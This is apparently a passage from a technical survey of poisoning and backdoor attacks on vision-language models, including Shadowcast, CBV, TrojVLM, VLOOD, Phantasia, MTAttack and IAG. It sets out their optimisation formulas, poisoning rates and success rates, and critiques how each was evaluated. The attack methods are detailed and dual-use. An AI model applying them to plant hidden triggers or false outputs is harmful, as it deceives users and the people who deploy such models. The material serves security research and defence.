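To make a model take Donald Trump for Joe Biden, the Shadowcast attacker alters photographs of Biden and leaves those of Trump alone. Each altered photograph still shows Biden and its caption still names him, but its features resemble those of a Trump photograph. Write $x_d$ for the Biden photograph, $x_o$ for the Trump photograph and *F* for the vision encoder. The attacker computes a poisoned picture $x_p$ by solving:

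$$\min_{x_p}\ \big\|F(x_p)-F(x_o)\big\|_2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \|x_p-x_d\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

Xu and colleagues used a perturbation budget *ε* of 8.

During fine-tuning, the language model receives the features $F(x_p)$ with a caption about Biden, and training raises the probability of that caption. Because $F(x_o)$ is almost identical to $F(x_p)$, the model also becomes more likely to name Biden when it is given the real Trump photograph. A single poisoned example would mainly affect one photograph, so the attacker matches many pictures of Biden to many different pictures of Trump, and the model learns to connect Biden's name with whatever the Trump pictures have in common. Ordinary photographs later cause the error, so by the strict definition Shadowcast is poisoning and not a backdoor.

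Each picture gets its own noise, which is easier to find than a single pattern that works for all pictures. Finding the noise took an average of 86 seconds per picture with LLaVA-1.5's encoder and one graphics card.

To write the captions, Xu and colleagues first had LLaVA-1.5 describe each picture, then had GPT-3.5-turbo rewrite the description to stress the chosen concept. The rewritten caption still fits the picture. The rewrite is needed because a model's description of a nutritious meal might list the ingredients without mentioning health, and the victim model would learn nothing about "healthy food" from it.

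### Shadowcast on LLaVA-1.5

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on 3,500 clean image descriptions and between 5 and 200 poisoned ones, with the encoder frozen. They tested the model on 200 new photographs per task, and counted the attack as successful if the answer named the false concept without mentioning the true one. With 30 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded more than 60% of the time on both mislabelling tasks. With 50 (1.4% of the training data), the model mistook Trump for Biden over 95% of the time, and a check-engine light for a low-fuel light over 80% of the time. Its scores on two general visual question-answering benchmarks hardly changed.

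In two further tasks, aimed at persuasion, the poisoned model was meant to describe hamburgers and fries as healthy food, and playing video games as good for children's physical health. GPT-3.5-turbo judged whether each answer made the false claim, and agreed with human judges 99% of the time. The attack worked on both tasks, but the video-game results have to be compared with a baseline, because LLaVA-1.5 already called the activity healthy for about half of the test pictures after fine-tuning on clean data alone.

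*EntropyScan* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attack on LLaVA-1.5-7B with four pairs of concepts. The average success rate was 48.8% at a poisoning rate of 0.57%, 81.4% at 1.42% and 95.2% at 4.28%, in line with the original results. At the lowest poisoning rate, 0.14%, it was 16.2%, but much of that may not be due to poisoning. If the four pairs were the original tasks, a 50% baseline on the video-game task would alone add 12.5 points to the average.

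Xu and colleagues also recruited 11 people to rate the persuasive answers for coherence and relevance to the picture. The poisoned models' answers stayed coherent, and their relevance fell slightly only for junk food. One answer about a hamburger and fries praised the tomatoes, cucumbers and lettuce as fresh vegetables, which suggests why relevance fell. The researchers told raters to ignore whether the claims were true and did not ask whether the answers had changed anyone's mind, so the ratings show only that the false answers read well.

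When Xu and colleagues computed the noise using InstructBLIP or MiniGPT-v2 and trained LLaVA-1.5 on the poisoned examples, the attack became weaker but usually still worked. Adding more poisoned examples raised the success rate in every case except the junk-food task with noise from MiniGPT-v2.

Compressing all the training images as JPEGs left the attack effective on three of the four tasks. When the attacker accounted for compression while computing the noise, success rates rose in most cases. Random resizing and cropping during training did not stop the attack either.

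### Failures of feature matching

*BackdoorVLM* tested whether Shadowcast could make LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B call cars bananas. The attack used 200 altered banana pictures, a poisoning rate of about 1%, and had a success rate of 0.0% on both models. *BackdoorVLM* attributes the failure to Shadowcast's design, which is meant for swapping similar kinds of concepts, such as two politicians or two warning lights, and does not carry over to unrelated ones.

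This is plausible because the features of a street scene encode much more than a car, and a caption about fruit fits none of it. A language model also probably assigns a low probability to "banana" when asked what has stopped at a junction.

But the two experiments also differ in their clean data, which could matter as much. The clean data in *BackdoorVLM* includes everyday photographs from COCO, many of which presumably show cars with correct captions. For this target, the researchers also kept unaltered examples about cars, to stop the swap from happening without a trigger. Shadowcast has no trigger, so if its run included those examples, they trained the model against the attacker's goal. The other experiment's 3,500 general image descriptions probably include few photographs of Trump to correct the false association.

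Other results also suggest that similarity is not the whole explanation. For comparison, *CBV* tests Shadowcast on making models mistake people for dogs, which are more alike than cars and bananas but still very different. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the attack succeeded 56% to 58% of the time on captions and 63% to 66% on visual questions across four models.

Similar concepts do not guarantee success either. In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) tried feature matching on preference training, in which a model sees two replies to the same picture and question and learns to favour the one marked as better. Feature matching made Qwen3-VL-2B mistake Trump for Biden only 12.5% of the time, and a red car for a blue one 1.8% of the time.

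### Matching the effect on training

Jian and Yang had more success when they aimed at the training update itself. Their poisoned examples show Biden, with the reply "Biden" correctly marked as better than "Trump". Let $g_p$ be the gradient of the training loss on these examples, which describes how the loss changes with each model parameter. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the margin by which the model prefers "Trump" to "Biden" on real photographs of Trump. The attacker changes the pixels, within a budget of 8, to maximise the cosine similarity:

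$$\frac{g_t\cdot g_p}{\|g_t\|_2\,\|g_p\|_2}$$

When the two gradients point the same way, each step that lowers the loss on the Biden examples also makes the model less likely to give the right answer about Trump. The attacker doesn't have to make one picture's features resemble another's. The method assumes the attacker has the victim model's starting parameters, which anyone can download for an open model. Jian and Yang report that the attack also transfers between models.

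These are the success rates on Qwen3-VL-2B, with poisoning rates of 2% for the Trump and traffic-light tasks and 5% for the car task:

| Poisoned examples | Trump named as Biden | Red car called blue | Red traffic light called green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct preferences, random noise | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Correct preferences, feature matching | 12.5% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Correct preferences, gradient matching | 79.8% | 66.5% | 98.0% |
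| Swapped preferences, clean pictures | 83.8% | 64.0% | 98.5% |

In the last row, the attacker marks the wrong reply as better, which a reviewer could spot. Gradient matching did about as well with correct preferences, at least in this setting. Like Shadowcast, this attack needs no trigger when the model is used.

### CBV, a backdoor with unchanged captions

CBV combines matching captions with a real trigger. In its main test, the attack aims to make the model describe people correctly in ordinary pictures but call them dogs when the picture carries the trigger. *CBV* assumes that the attacker can change only the images in an existing dataset and doesn't know which model the victim will train, so all the calculations use public models.

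The trigger is a universal perturbation, a single noise pattern that shifts the features of almost any picture. The attacker computes it on CLIP, which has an image encoder *φ* and a text encoder *ψ*. For pictures $I_i$ with correct captions $y_i$, the pattern *δ* should make the features of picture and caption as dissimilar as possible:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(\phi(I_i+\delta),\,\psi(y_i)\big)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\|\delta\|_p\le\rho$$

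The limit *ρ* keeps the pattern faint. The pattern only has to move features away from the correct caption, whereas BadVision's trigger moves them towards a chosen picture. Because the pattern's effect is similar across pictures, the trained layers have a consistent signal to learn.

If the attacker added this pattern to a photograph of people and captioned it "dogs", the caption would not match the image, so the false association has to come from the image's features, as in Shadowcast. To make the model describe people as dogs, the natural choice is to take a photograph of a dog with its true caption and alter the photograph so that its features resemble those of a triggered photograph of people. The model then learns to output "dog" when it receives such features.

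CBV makes the alteration with a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture in many small steps. The attacker partly covers the clean photograph with noise and lets the generator restore it. At each step *t*, the generator has a direction *s* that leads to a more natural picture. CBV adds two further directions:

$$s'=s+\lambda_I\,\nabla_{x_t}\cos\big(\phi(\tilde x_t),\phi(I_{\text{trig}})\big)+\lambda_T\,\nabla_{x_t}\cos\big(\phi(\tilde x_t),\psi(y_{\text{trig}})\big)$$

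Here $x_t$ is the partly restored picture, $\tilde x_t$ is the generator's current estimate of the finished one, and $I_{\text{trig}}$ and $y_{\text{trig}}$ are the triggered picture and its description. The first added term pulls the features towards the triggered picture, and the second pulls them towards its description. The weights $\lambda_I$ and $\lambda_T$ set the strength of each pull. The generator also steers the result towards a natural image throughout, whereas Shadowcast adds noise without this guidance.

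A mask *M* then confines the change to the important part of the photograph. To find that part, the attacker uses Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the regions that most affect an image classifier's decision. The final picture combines the clean photograph *I* with the generated one, *Î*:

$$I_{\text{poison}}=(1-M)\odot I+M\odot\hat I$$

The researchers chose this design because people easily notice specks of noise in a plain background, such as a sky.

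### CBV's success rates

*CBV* poisons 5% of the data and tests captioning on COCO and question answering on VQAv2. It compares its attack with five older clean-label methods designed for image or video classifiers. The table gives the best result of the five for each model and task.

| Model | CBV, captions | Best older method, captions | CBV, questions | Best older method, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
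| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 85.77% | 11.54% | 84.89% | 10.15% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 83.83% | 11.96% | 85.87% | 10.65% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.12% | 12.46% | 83.58% | 13.54% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 87.71% | 14.58% | 85.55% | 11.81% |

According to the researchers, the older methods fail because a model that writes captions draws on much more of the picture than a classifier, which needs only enough information to pick a class. The older methods may have done worse than the table suggests, because any answer containing the word "dog" counted as a success, and some photographs of people also contain dogs. The results do not include a rate for pictures without the trigger, which would show how often answers mentioned a dog anyway.

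Four backdoors with false captions, including VL-Trojan and TrojVLM, succeeded 88% to 95% of the time on the same models and tasks. Keeping the captions true therefore lowered the success rate by only a few points in most cases. But the attack still needed a sizable share of the training data to be poisoned. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, CBV succeeded about 60% of the time at a poisoning rate of 2% and almost 80% at 4%.

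LLaVA-1.5's performance on clean inputs fell somewhat, with its CIDEr score dropping from 131.2 to 121.1 and its question-answering accuracy from 78.2% to 74.9%. The false-caption attacks caused similar losses, so the drop seems to come from poisoned training in general.

The universal perturbation contributes less than its place in the design suggests. In a test apparently run on LLaVA-1.5-7B, CBV succeeded on 84.3% of captions with this trigger, 78.4% with an ordinary patch and 74.2% with plain noise. The description $y_{\text{trig}}$ mattered more. Removing it lowered the success rate from 85.8% to 74.5% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 83.8% to 72.1% on MiniGPT-v2. Even with an ordinary patch, CBV did far better than any older clean-label method, so most of its advantage probably comes from how it makes the poisoned images.

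CBV also works with unrelated concepts. Under the attack, LLaVA-1.5-7B described cars as jellyfish in 84.3% of captions and broccoli as motorcycles in 85.7%. This makes it harder to explain Shadowcast's failure with cars and bananas by the choice of concepts alone, although CBV used five times the poisoning rate and had a trigger to distinguish images the model should misdescribe from those it should describe correctly.

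### Natural-looking pictures and similar pictures

Someone inspecting a downloaded dataset usually doesn't have the original images for comparison. A poisoned image therefore doesn't need to closely resemble the original, as long as it looks like an ordinary photograph that fits its caption. *CBV* aims for this and uses similarity scores only as a reference.

By those scores, CBV changes pictures a great deal, about as much as fairly strong noise does. With the mask, its average LPIPS was about 0.24 and its SSIM 0.71. Without the mask, they were 0.27 and 0.55, so confining the change helped. Further tests with masks from different classifiers gave a PSNR of 23 to 24 dB, roughly the result of changing every pixel value by 16 or more. The LPIPS matches that of noise with a budget of 16 in *RAID*, and the SSIM is somewhat better.

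None of these scores measures whether a picture looks natural. The only evidence for that is a set of example pictures chosen by the researchers, with no ratings from viewers. A test with viewers would be especially useful because the mask covers the most important part of the picture. If the generator distorts the dog, the caption no longer fits well, and an inspector is likely to be looking at the dog.

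The comparison may also be unfair to the older attacks. CBV's examples show Shadowcast pictures with visible specks, but its researchers gave all the older methods a "perturbation rate" of 0.1. If this means a tenth of the full pixel range, the budget was about 25, three times what Xu and colleagues used. Xu and colleagues also rely on example pictures to show that their changes are invisible, since their human raters judged only the model's answers. The viewer studies described earlier disagree widely on how visible changes are at a budget of 8.

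An automatic check may detect poisoned examples that a person misses. A Shadowcast picture of Biden has features close to those of Trump photographs, so its nearest neighbours in an encoder's feature space would mostly have captions about Trump, while its own caption names Biden. This mismatch is hard for the attacker to remove because the attack depends on it. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons of this kind to find poisoned examples whose pictures and texts look plausible together.

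### What counts as clean-label

Xu and colleagues call Shadowcast a clean-label attack because each image appears to match its caption. *CBV* defines a clean-label attack as one that starts from an existing dataset and changes no labels, so it lists Shadowcast with the dirty-label attacks. Shadowcast rewrites the captions, so it cannot poison a given set of image-text pairs by changing only the images.

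Other researchers divide the attacks differently. Ye and colleagues classify Shadowcast as "label poisoning", separate from attacks with triggers. Jian and Yang discuss both Shadowcast and CBV under clean-label attacks, but separately note whether an attack alters only images, as CBV does, and whether it works on unaltered inputs, as Shadowcast does.

The wider definition is the useful one for someone who reads through a dataset, because a rewritten caption that fits its image looks the same as an original one. The narrower definition matters when the defender has a trusted copy of the captions, or when the attacker can replace image files but not the text stored with them. In those cases Shadowcast would fail or leave evidence, while CBV could still work, though a trusted copy of the images would expose both attacks.

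## What the backdoored model is made to say

An attacker has to choose a target output as well as a trigger, and the target affects how easily the model learns the backdoor and how soon a user would notice it. *BackdoorVLM* tests five kinds of target. One makes the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. For the other four, the table gives invented replies to the question "What is happening here?" about a photograph of a car. The normal reply is "A red car is waiting at a crossing." The last two columns give the highest attack success rate (ASR) of any trigger in the benchmark at a poisoning rate of about 1%.

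| Target | Triggered reply | Success means that | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced refusal | "I am unable to answer that." | The reply is exactly the chosen refusal | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Added sentence | "A red car is waiting at a crossing. Buy your next car from Bolt Motors." | The reply ends with exactly the chosen sentence | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Swapped concept | "A red piano is waiting at a crossing." | The false name appears in place of the true one | 77.5% | 77.5% |
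| Chosen picture | "A bowl of fruit stands on a kitchen table." | The reply names the main subject of the chosen picture | 99.7% | 99.6% |

Swapping one concept for another is the hardest. Even with 5% of the data poisoned, the best result on LLaVA-1.5-7B was 82.3%. This is probably because little of the training loss teaches the swap. With a fixed refusal, once the model has written the first few words, the rest follow almost automatically. A false name has to appear at a different place in each reply, inside a sentence that is otherwise true. If a poisoned reply has 20 tokens and only one differs from the normal reply, the other 19 terms of its loss teach ordinary captioning. In the benchmark's swap of cars for bananas, the correct examples about cars also pulled the model back towards the true name.

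Replies about a chosen picture also vary, but the models learned them easily. To write the poisoned replies, the researchers gave LLaVA-1.5 the chosen picture, the Mona Lisa, with each original question and told it to point out any mismatch. Asked about a dog's ears, it might reply that the picture is a portrait of a woman and contains no dog. All these replies are about the same picture, which probably makes them easier to learn than a single false word in a true description.

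Refusals are scored more strictly than replies about the chosen picture. A refusal that differs from the chosen one by a single word counts as a failure, even though the user still gets no answer. A reply about the chosen picture only has to name its subject, even if the rest is inaccurate. Strict scoring is unlikely to explain the low scores for swaps, because refusals reached 100% under the stricter rule.

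### Inserting a phrase into a correct reply

A user who can see the photograph will notice if the reply describes something that isn't there, such as a piano at a crossing. Some attacks therefore keep the reply accurate and only insert a phrase. *TrojVLM* (Lyu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) inserts the target text at a random position in a correct caption or answer. The attacker controls the training of BLIP-2 and trains only the connector between its frozen vision encoder and frozen language model. In a poisoned example, a picture with a small patch added is paired with a caption such as "a dog runs banana along the beach", where "banana" is the target text.

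The ordinary loss works poorly on such captions. It trains the model to write "banana" after "runs" and "along" after "banana". The language model learned from its original training text that these sequences are very unlikely, and fine-tuning on a small dataset can't teach them without disturbing its normal language. After training with this loss alone, the model sometimes repeated the target text or wrote nonsense such as "eating a spoon".

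Lyu and colleagues add a semantic preservation loss, which compares meanings as well as exact words. The language model represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers in which related words tend to have similar values. Let $\hat e_t$ be the embedding that the model predicts at position *t*, and $e_t$ the embedding of the correct token. For a reply of *T* tokens, the loss is:

$$L_{\text{SP}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\cos(\hat e_t,\,e_t)$$

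The attacker adds this term to the ordinary loss for both clean and poisoned examples. Suppose the correct word is "dog" and two versions of the model both give it a probability of 0.5, so their ordinary loss is the same. If the predicted embedding has a cosine similarity to "dog" of 0.8 in the first version and 0.3 in the second, the added term gives the first version a lower loss because its prediction is closer in meaning.

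Lyu and colleagues check the rest of a triggered reply by deleting the target text and scoring what remains. This is a fair test of whether the model still describes the picture, but it doesn't measure how suspicious the reply looks. Users see the target text too, and a stray "banana" in the middle of a caption would puzzle most of them. The researchers also tried a sentence and a web address as target texts, but these would look just as odd at a random position.

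### VLOOD and training on other data

The TrojVLM attacker has all of the original training data. *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes VLOOD, an attack for someone who has only a finished model and 3,000 image-text pairs from a different dataset. The attacker makes a poisoned copy of each pair, with a patch in the image and a fixed phrase in the text, and trains the connector on all 6,000 pairs.

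Training on this data with the ordinary loss creates the backdoor but does not limit it to triggered pictures. On Flickr8k, BLIP-2 inserted the phrase into 99.9% of captions for triggered pictures and 62.7% of captions for clean ones. VLOOD has three components meant to fix this while keeping triggered captions accurate.

Clean knowledge preservation compares the backdoored model $\tilde F$ with the original model *F* on the *N* clean examples:

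$$L_{\text{CKP}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(I,x)\in D_{\text{clean}}} \mathrm{KL}\big(F(I,x)\,\|\,\tilde F(I,x)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when each possible next word has the same probability under both models, and it grows as the models' probabilities differ more.

Conceptual consistency preservation applies to the poisoned examples. Like TrojVLM's extra loss, it compares predicted embeddings with correct ones, but it adds up the absolute differences between their entries and then squeezes the result into a fixed range:

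$$S=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|\hat e_t-e_t\|_1\qquad\qquad L_{\text{CCP}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-S}}$$

The third component is a weight *λ* that changes during training. It rises when the model is doing better on clean examples than on poisoned ones, and falls when the reverse is true. The full loss is:

$$L=(1-\lambda)\,(L_{\text{clean}}+L_{\text{CKP}})+\lambda\,(L_{\text{poisoned}}+L_{\text{CCP}})$$

The researchers tested each component on BLIP-2 with captions for Flickr8k. An unattacked model had a CIDEr score of 113.5.

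| Training loss | Phrase in clean captions | Phrase in triggered captions | CIDEr, clean | CIDEr, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 62.7% | 99.9% | 111.9 | 111.4 |
| With clean knowledge preservation | 0.0% | 0.0% | 114.0 | 111.6 |
| With conceptual consistency preservation | 85.2% | 99.9% | 107.6 | 109.5 |
| With the changing weight | 0.0% | 99.9% | 104.0 | 109.7 |
| All three (VLOOD) | 0.0% | 99.9% | 115.0 | 110.7 |

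Clean knowledge preservation alone erased the backdoor. The changing weight alone confined the backdoor to triggered pictures but made clean captions worse. Combining the two avoided both problems. Conceptual consistency preservation seems to contribute little, since adding it to the ordinary loss lowered the score on triggered pictures. One reason may be that its formula flattens as *S* grows, with a slope of 0.25 at *S* = 0 but about 0.00005 at *S* = 10. Embeddings with hundreds or thousands of entries can easily differ by more than 10 in total, and the loss then hardly changes the model.

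VLOOD as a whole improved on an ordinary patch attack. On COCO, BLIP-2's CIDEr score was 135.1 for clean pictures and 122.1 for triggered ones, compared with 120.4 and 114.1 under the ordinary attack. VLOOD did more damage to visual question answering, where BLIP-2's score on clean questions fell from 45.0 to 39.4 on OK-VQA and from 66.1 to 60.9 on VQAv2. Lyu and colleagues therefore did not fully preserve the model's normal behaviour. The phrase appeared in about 98% of triggered answers on both datasets.

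### BadToken and single words

BadToken replaces individual words in a reply or adds new ones. The attacker controls the training and, according to *BackdoorVLM*, uses LoRA to train every part of the model with three loss terms. An effectiveness loss and a utility loss divide the weight between poisoned and clean examples. An embedding loss keeps the image features close to those of a clean encoder and connector, so that the model still processes ordinary images correctly.

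In the benchmark's test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, with a noise patch and 5% of the data poisoned, BadToken produced a fixed refusal for 99.9% of triggered inputs. But the model scored 65.6 on visual questions, down from 76.7 before any fine-tuning. LoRA training of the whole model without BadToken's losses gave 72.4, so the embedding loss evidently did not preserve the model's usefulness. BadToken also failed to swap cars for bananas. The model wrote "banana" for 25.7% of triggered inputs and 20.3% of clean ones, so the trigger made little difference.

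This is a poor result for an attack that specialises in single words, but BadToken's loss functions may not be the main cause. LoRA training of the whole model without those functions did about as badly on the swap, at 21.1% with the trigger and 12.8% without it. When the researchers left the vision encoder out of the LoRA training, the figures were 82.3% and 0.0%. They kept BadToken's original loss weights, and note that different training methods need their own settings to balance the attack against usefulness. They did not test BadToken with an added sentence.

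### Phantasia and the hidden question

The backdoor in *Phantasia*, published in April 2026, makes the triggered model answer the attacker's hidden question instead of the user's. The replies therefore contain no fixed phrase or out-of-place wording for a filter to find. In one of the paper's examples, a model used in a self-driving car is asked for the closest object and names the second closest. Each false reply mentions something actually in the picture. Shadowcast's persuasive answers about junk food also fit the picture, but they do not need a trigger.

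The Phantasia attacker trains the model on public data and then releases it. The trigger is faint random noise. The attacker creates the false replies by having LLaVA answer the hidden question about each clean picture. This question must suit most pictures. If it were "Which sport are the people playing?", the model would keep replying that nobody is playing a sport, which would reveal the backdoor. The hidden question must also call for the same form of reply as the user's question, such as a few words or a full description.

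Training has two stages. A teacher model first learns to answer the hidden question when it receives that question together with a triggered picture. The student, which is the model that the attacker will release, then receives the same picture with the user's question and learns to reply as the teacher did. Its loss is:

$$L_{\text{student}}=L_{\text{LM}}+\alpha L_{\text{attn}}+\beta L_{\text{logits}}$$

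$L_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary loss on clean and poisoned examples. $L_{\text{attn}}$ is the mean squared difference between the two models' attention maps, which show how strongly each part of the picture influences the reply. $L_{\text{logits}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their probabilities for the next word. The last two terms together train the student to base its false reply on the relevant part of the picture.

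These are the success rates for triggered pictures:

| Model | Questions from OK-VQA | Captions for Flickr8k | Captions, according to a language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 73.07% | 20.42% | 100% |
| BLIP-2 | 68.50% | 11.29% | 100% |
| LLaVA | 43.12% | 14.01% | 100% |

The two columns for captions differ only in the scoring rule. When a user asked for a caption, the triggered model was supposed to write an advertising slogan inspired by the scene. The ordinary ASR measures how closely the output resembles a reference slogan, but one scene can inspire many good slogans. The judge instead checked whether the output did what the attacker intended. For visual questions, the hidden question asked which colours were most prominent, which has fewer possible answers, so comparing the output with a reference makes more sense.

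The teacher made little difference on OK-VQA. A simpler attack, which fine-tuned BLIP on the same kind of false answers without a teacher, reached 72.66%, less than half a point behind Phantasia. The gap was wider for captions, where the simpler attack reached 14.89% and Phantasia 20.42%. The gap also varied with the hidden question. When that question asked for the biggest object in the picture, Phantasia led the next best method on captions by 22.82 points.

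The main tests also used replies that would fool few users. Someone who asks what a man is holding and gets the answer "blue and white", or who asks for a description and gets a slogan, will know that something is wrong. A reply that names the second-closest object would be much harder to notice, but the researchers did not test this.

### Several targets in one training run

*MTAttack* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025; AAAI 2026) describes an attack that plants several backdoors at once. Each trigger has its own target, so an attacker could use one noise pattern to make the model describe Joe Biden and another to make it describe Taylor Swift. The attacker has access to the victim's vision encoder and can add training examples, but does not control the training.

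Combining several ordinary triggers often fails because the model confuses them. In one test, researchers computed four separate VL-Trojan triggers and poisoned Qwen2.5-VL-7B with all of them. On Flickr-30K, the model gave the right target for 40.75% of triggered pictures and one of the other three targets for 46.20%. The frozen encoder had produced overlapping features for the triggers.

MTAttack computes all *N* triggers together. It gives each trigger *i* a prototype $p_i$, a point in the encoder's feature space around which the pictures with that trigger should gather. A further prototype, $p_0$, stands for clean pictures. Write $v_i$ for the features of a picture with trigger *i*, and $s(i,k)$ for the cosine similarity between $v_i$ and $p_k$. The attacker adjusts the triggers and prototypes to minimise a weighted sum of two terms, averaged over sample pictures:

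$$L_{\text{separate}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s(i,i)}}{\sum_{k=0}^{N}e^{s(i,k)}}\qquad\qquad L_{\text{gather}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|v_i-p_i\|_2^2$$

The separation term is the loss of a classifier that predicts a picture's trigger from its features. With four triggers and no separation, each fraction would be 1/5. Lowering the loss makes each picture more similar to its own prototype and less similar to the other prototypes. The gathering term keeps pictures with the same trigger close together.

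A prototype doesn't have to resemble its target. The trigger for Joe Biden moves pictures to an otherwise unused region of the feature space, and the poisoned examples link that region to a caption about Biden. The attacker can therefore use the same triggers to poison another model with different targets. When Wang and colleagues replaced the descriptions of people with descriptions of road signs, the four triggers succeeded 96.80% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

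The next table gives the results for four targets on Flickr-30K. Each cell contains the attack success rate (ASR), followed by the share of triggered pictures for which the model gave a wrong target.

| Trigger | MiniGPT-v2 | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTAttack | 99.03% / 0.20% | 98.13% / 1.85% | 95.55% / 4.25% |
| VL-Trojan | 75.83% / 22.50% | 92.18% / 7.73% | 40.75% / 46.20% |
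| Blended pictures | 71.95% / 27.28% | 92.35% / 7.43% | 45.45% / 46.05% |
| SIG wave patterns | 21.03% / 54.80% | 27.93% / 69.43% | 7.83% / 24.90% |

With eight targets on LLaVA-1.5-7B, MTAttack still succeeded 96.83% of the time. But blended pictures also worked well on that model, so confusion is a much bigger obstacle on the other two models. This limits what we can learn from the test of the separate loss terms. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, with four targets and pictures from COCO, the attack succeeded more than 98% of the time with either term alone. The researchers did not repeat the test on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where a difference would be more likely to appear.

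The attack needs many poisoned pictures and fairly strong noise. Wang and colleagues added 3,200 poisoned pictures for four targets and 6,400 for eight, with a perturbation budget of 24, three times the most common one. With a budget of 16, the ASR for four targets on Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell to 91.83%, and the model gave a wrong target for 7.43% of pictures. The attacker also has to choose every target before the victim trains the model, whereas the programmable backdoor described earlier accepts new captions afterwards.

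### Making the model locate the wrong object

Nearly all of this work covers image captioning and visual question answering. *BackdoorVLM* describes visual grounding, where the reply names an object and gives its bounding box, as a core task for these models, but tests only captioning and question answering. TrojVLM, VLOOD and Phantasia use the same two tasks, and MTAttack uses only captioning. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) attack grounding in *IAG*.

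A fixed reply makes little sense when the task is to locate an object in a picture, so the trigger has to describe the object that the attacker wants the model to locate in each picture. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to find the "Cancel" button on a web page, and the attacker wants the agent to click on an advertisement. A fixed box might cover the advertisement on one page and an empty margin on the next. A backdoor that always locates "the hamburger" is useless in a picture without one. Preparing a separate trigger for every object doesn't work either, because new pictures contain objects that were not in the training data.

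IAG therefore computes a new trigger for each picture. A clean model's embedding layer first turns the attacker's description, such as "the wine bottle on the left", into a list of numbers $z_o$. A generator network *G* then takes the picture *x* and the description, and produces a faint pattern that the attacker adds to the picture:

$$x' = x + G(x,\,z_o)$$

The generator is a U-Net, a network that shrinks a picture to a compact summary and expands it again, with direct connections that preserve fine detail. An attention mechanism brings in the description at several points during the expansion.

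The attacker trains the generator and the LVLM together and then publishes the LVLM. To make a poisoned example, the attacker takes a picture in which people have already labelled several objects and picks one as the target. The question asks about a different object, but the response gives the target's box. The training loss is:

$$L=L_{\text{LM}}+\beta\,(\alpha_1L_{\text{pixel}}+\alpha_2L_{\text{LPIPS}})$$

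$L_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary loss on clean and poisoned examples. The other terms keep the triggered picture close to the original, both in its pixel values and in the network features that LPIPS compares. Training the generator and the LVLM together gave an ASR of 66.9% for InternVL-2.5-8B on RefCOCO, a dataset of objects in everyday photographs. When Li and colleagues trained the generator first and the LVLM afterwards, the ASR fell to 50.1%.

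An attack counts as successful if the overlap between the predicted box and the target's box scores above 0.5. The score is the area that both boxes cover divided by the area that at least one of them covers. If the target's box is 100 pixels square and the model predicts a box of the same size 30 pixels to the right, the score is 7,000/13,000, or 0.54, so the attack succeeds. At 40 pixels, the score is 0.43 and the attack fails. For ShowUI, a dataset of web pages, the centre of the predicted box only has to fall inside the target's box.

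The main experiments poisoned 5% of the data. Each cell below gives IAG's attack success rate and then the highest rate among four comparison methods that Li and colleagues adapted from image classification.

| Dataset | LLaVA-1.5-7B | InternVL-2.5-8B | Ferret-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 58.9% / 55.2% | 66.9% / 65.5% | 48.9% / 35.6% |
| RefCOCO+ | 54.7% / 51.1% | 68.1% / 63.8% | 40.7% / 34.8% |
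| RefCOCOg | 47.3% / 45.3% | 50.2% / 52.4% | 35.3% / 29.0% |
| Flickr30k Entities | 40.0% / 33.6% | 45.8% / 34.5% | 53.8% / 48.1% |
| ShowUI | 25.7% / 20.7% | 32.3% / 16.0% | 34.7% / 26.0% |

IAG came first in 11 of the 12 settings with photographs and in all three with web pages. On clean inputs, grounding accuracy fell by less than three percentage points in every case. The lead of 11.9% to 32.8% that the paper claims on Flickr30k Entities is a relative difference. In percentage points, the lead was 5.7 to 11.3 on that dataset and as small as 1.4 on RefCOCO.

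Imperio, which also computes its triggers from a text, nearly always came second. One-to-N, which uses a fixed trigger for each target, never succeeded more than 4.9% of the time. These results support the argument against fixed triggers, but they are weaker evidence that the U-Net makes a large difference.

The triggers are fairly faint. Their average PSNR was between 31 and 32 dB, slightly above the minimum for a perturbation budget of 8, and their LPIPS was about 0.04 or less. Li and colleagues infer from such scores that people would not notice the change.

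The attack depends on the altered model. When Li and colleagues trained only the generator and left the LVLM clean, the attack success rate on RefCOCO was 3.9% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 4.2% for InternVL-2.5-8B. Writing "Here is the grounding target" on the object in small letters was no more effective.

### How far results on replies apply to grounding

An LVLM outputs box coordinates as tokens, as it does captions, and learns both with the same loss, so some findings about replies should also apply to boxes. For example, a faint patch that a frozen encoder barely registers will be as hard to link to a box as to a sentence. An attacker could presumably plant one fixed box as easily as one fixed refusal, but the box would rarely mark anything useful.

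Attacks that insert a fixed phrase succeed almost every time, whereas IAG's best success rate was 68.1%. It is fairer to compare IAG with attacks whose false replies depend on the picture, such as Phantasia, which succeeded 43% to 73% of the time on OK-VQA. Even this comparison is rough, because the attacks use different models and scoring rules, and IAG's target can be an object that never appeared in training. The model's ordinary accuracy also limits the attack. A clean LLaVA-1.5-7B, fine-tuned for the task, found the right element on only 63.7% of ShowUI's test items, so an attacker could hardly expect it to find a chosen element much more often.

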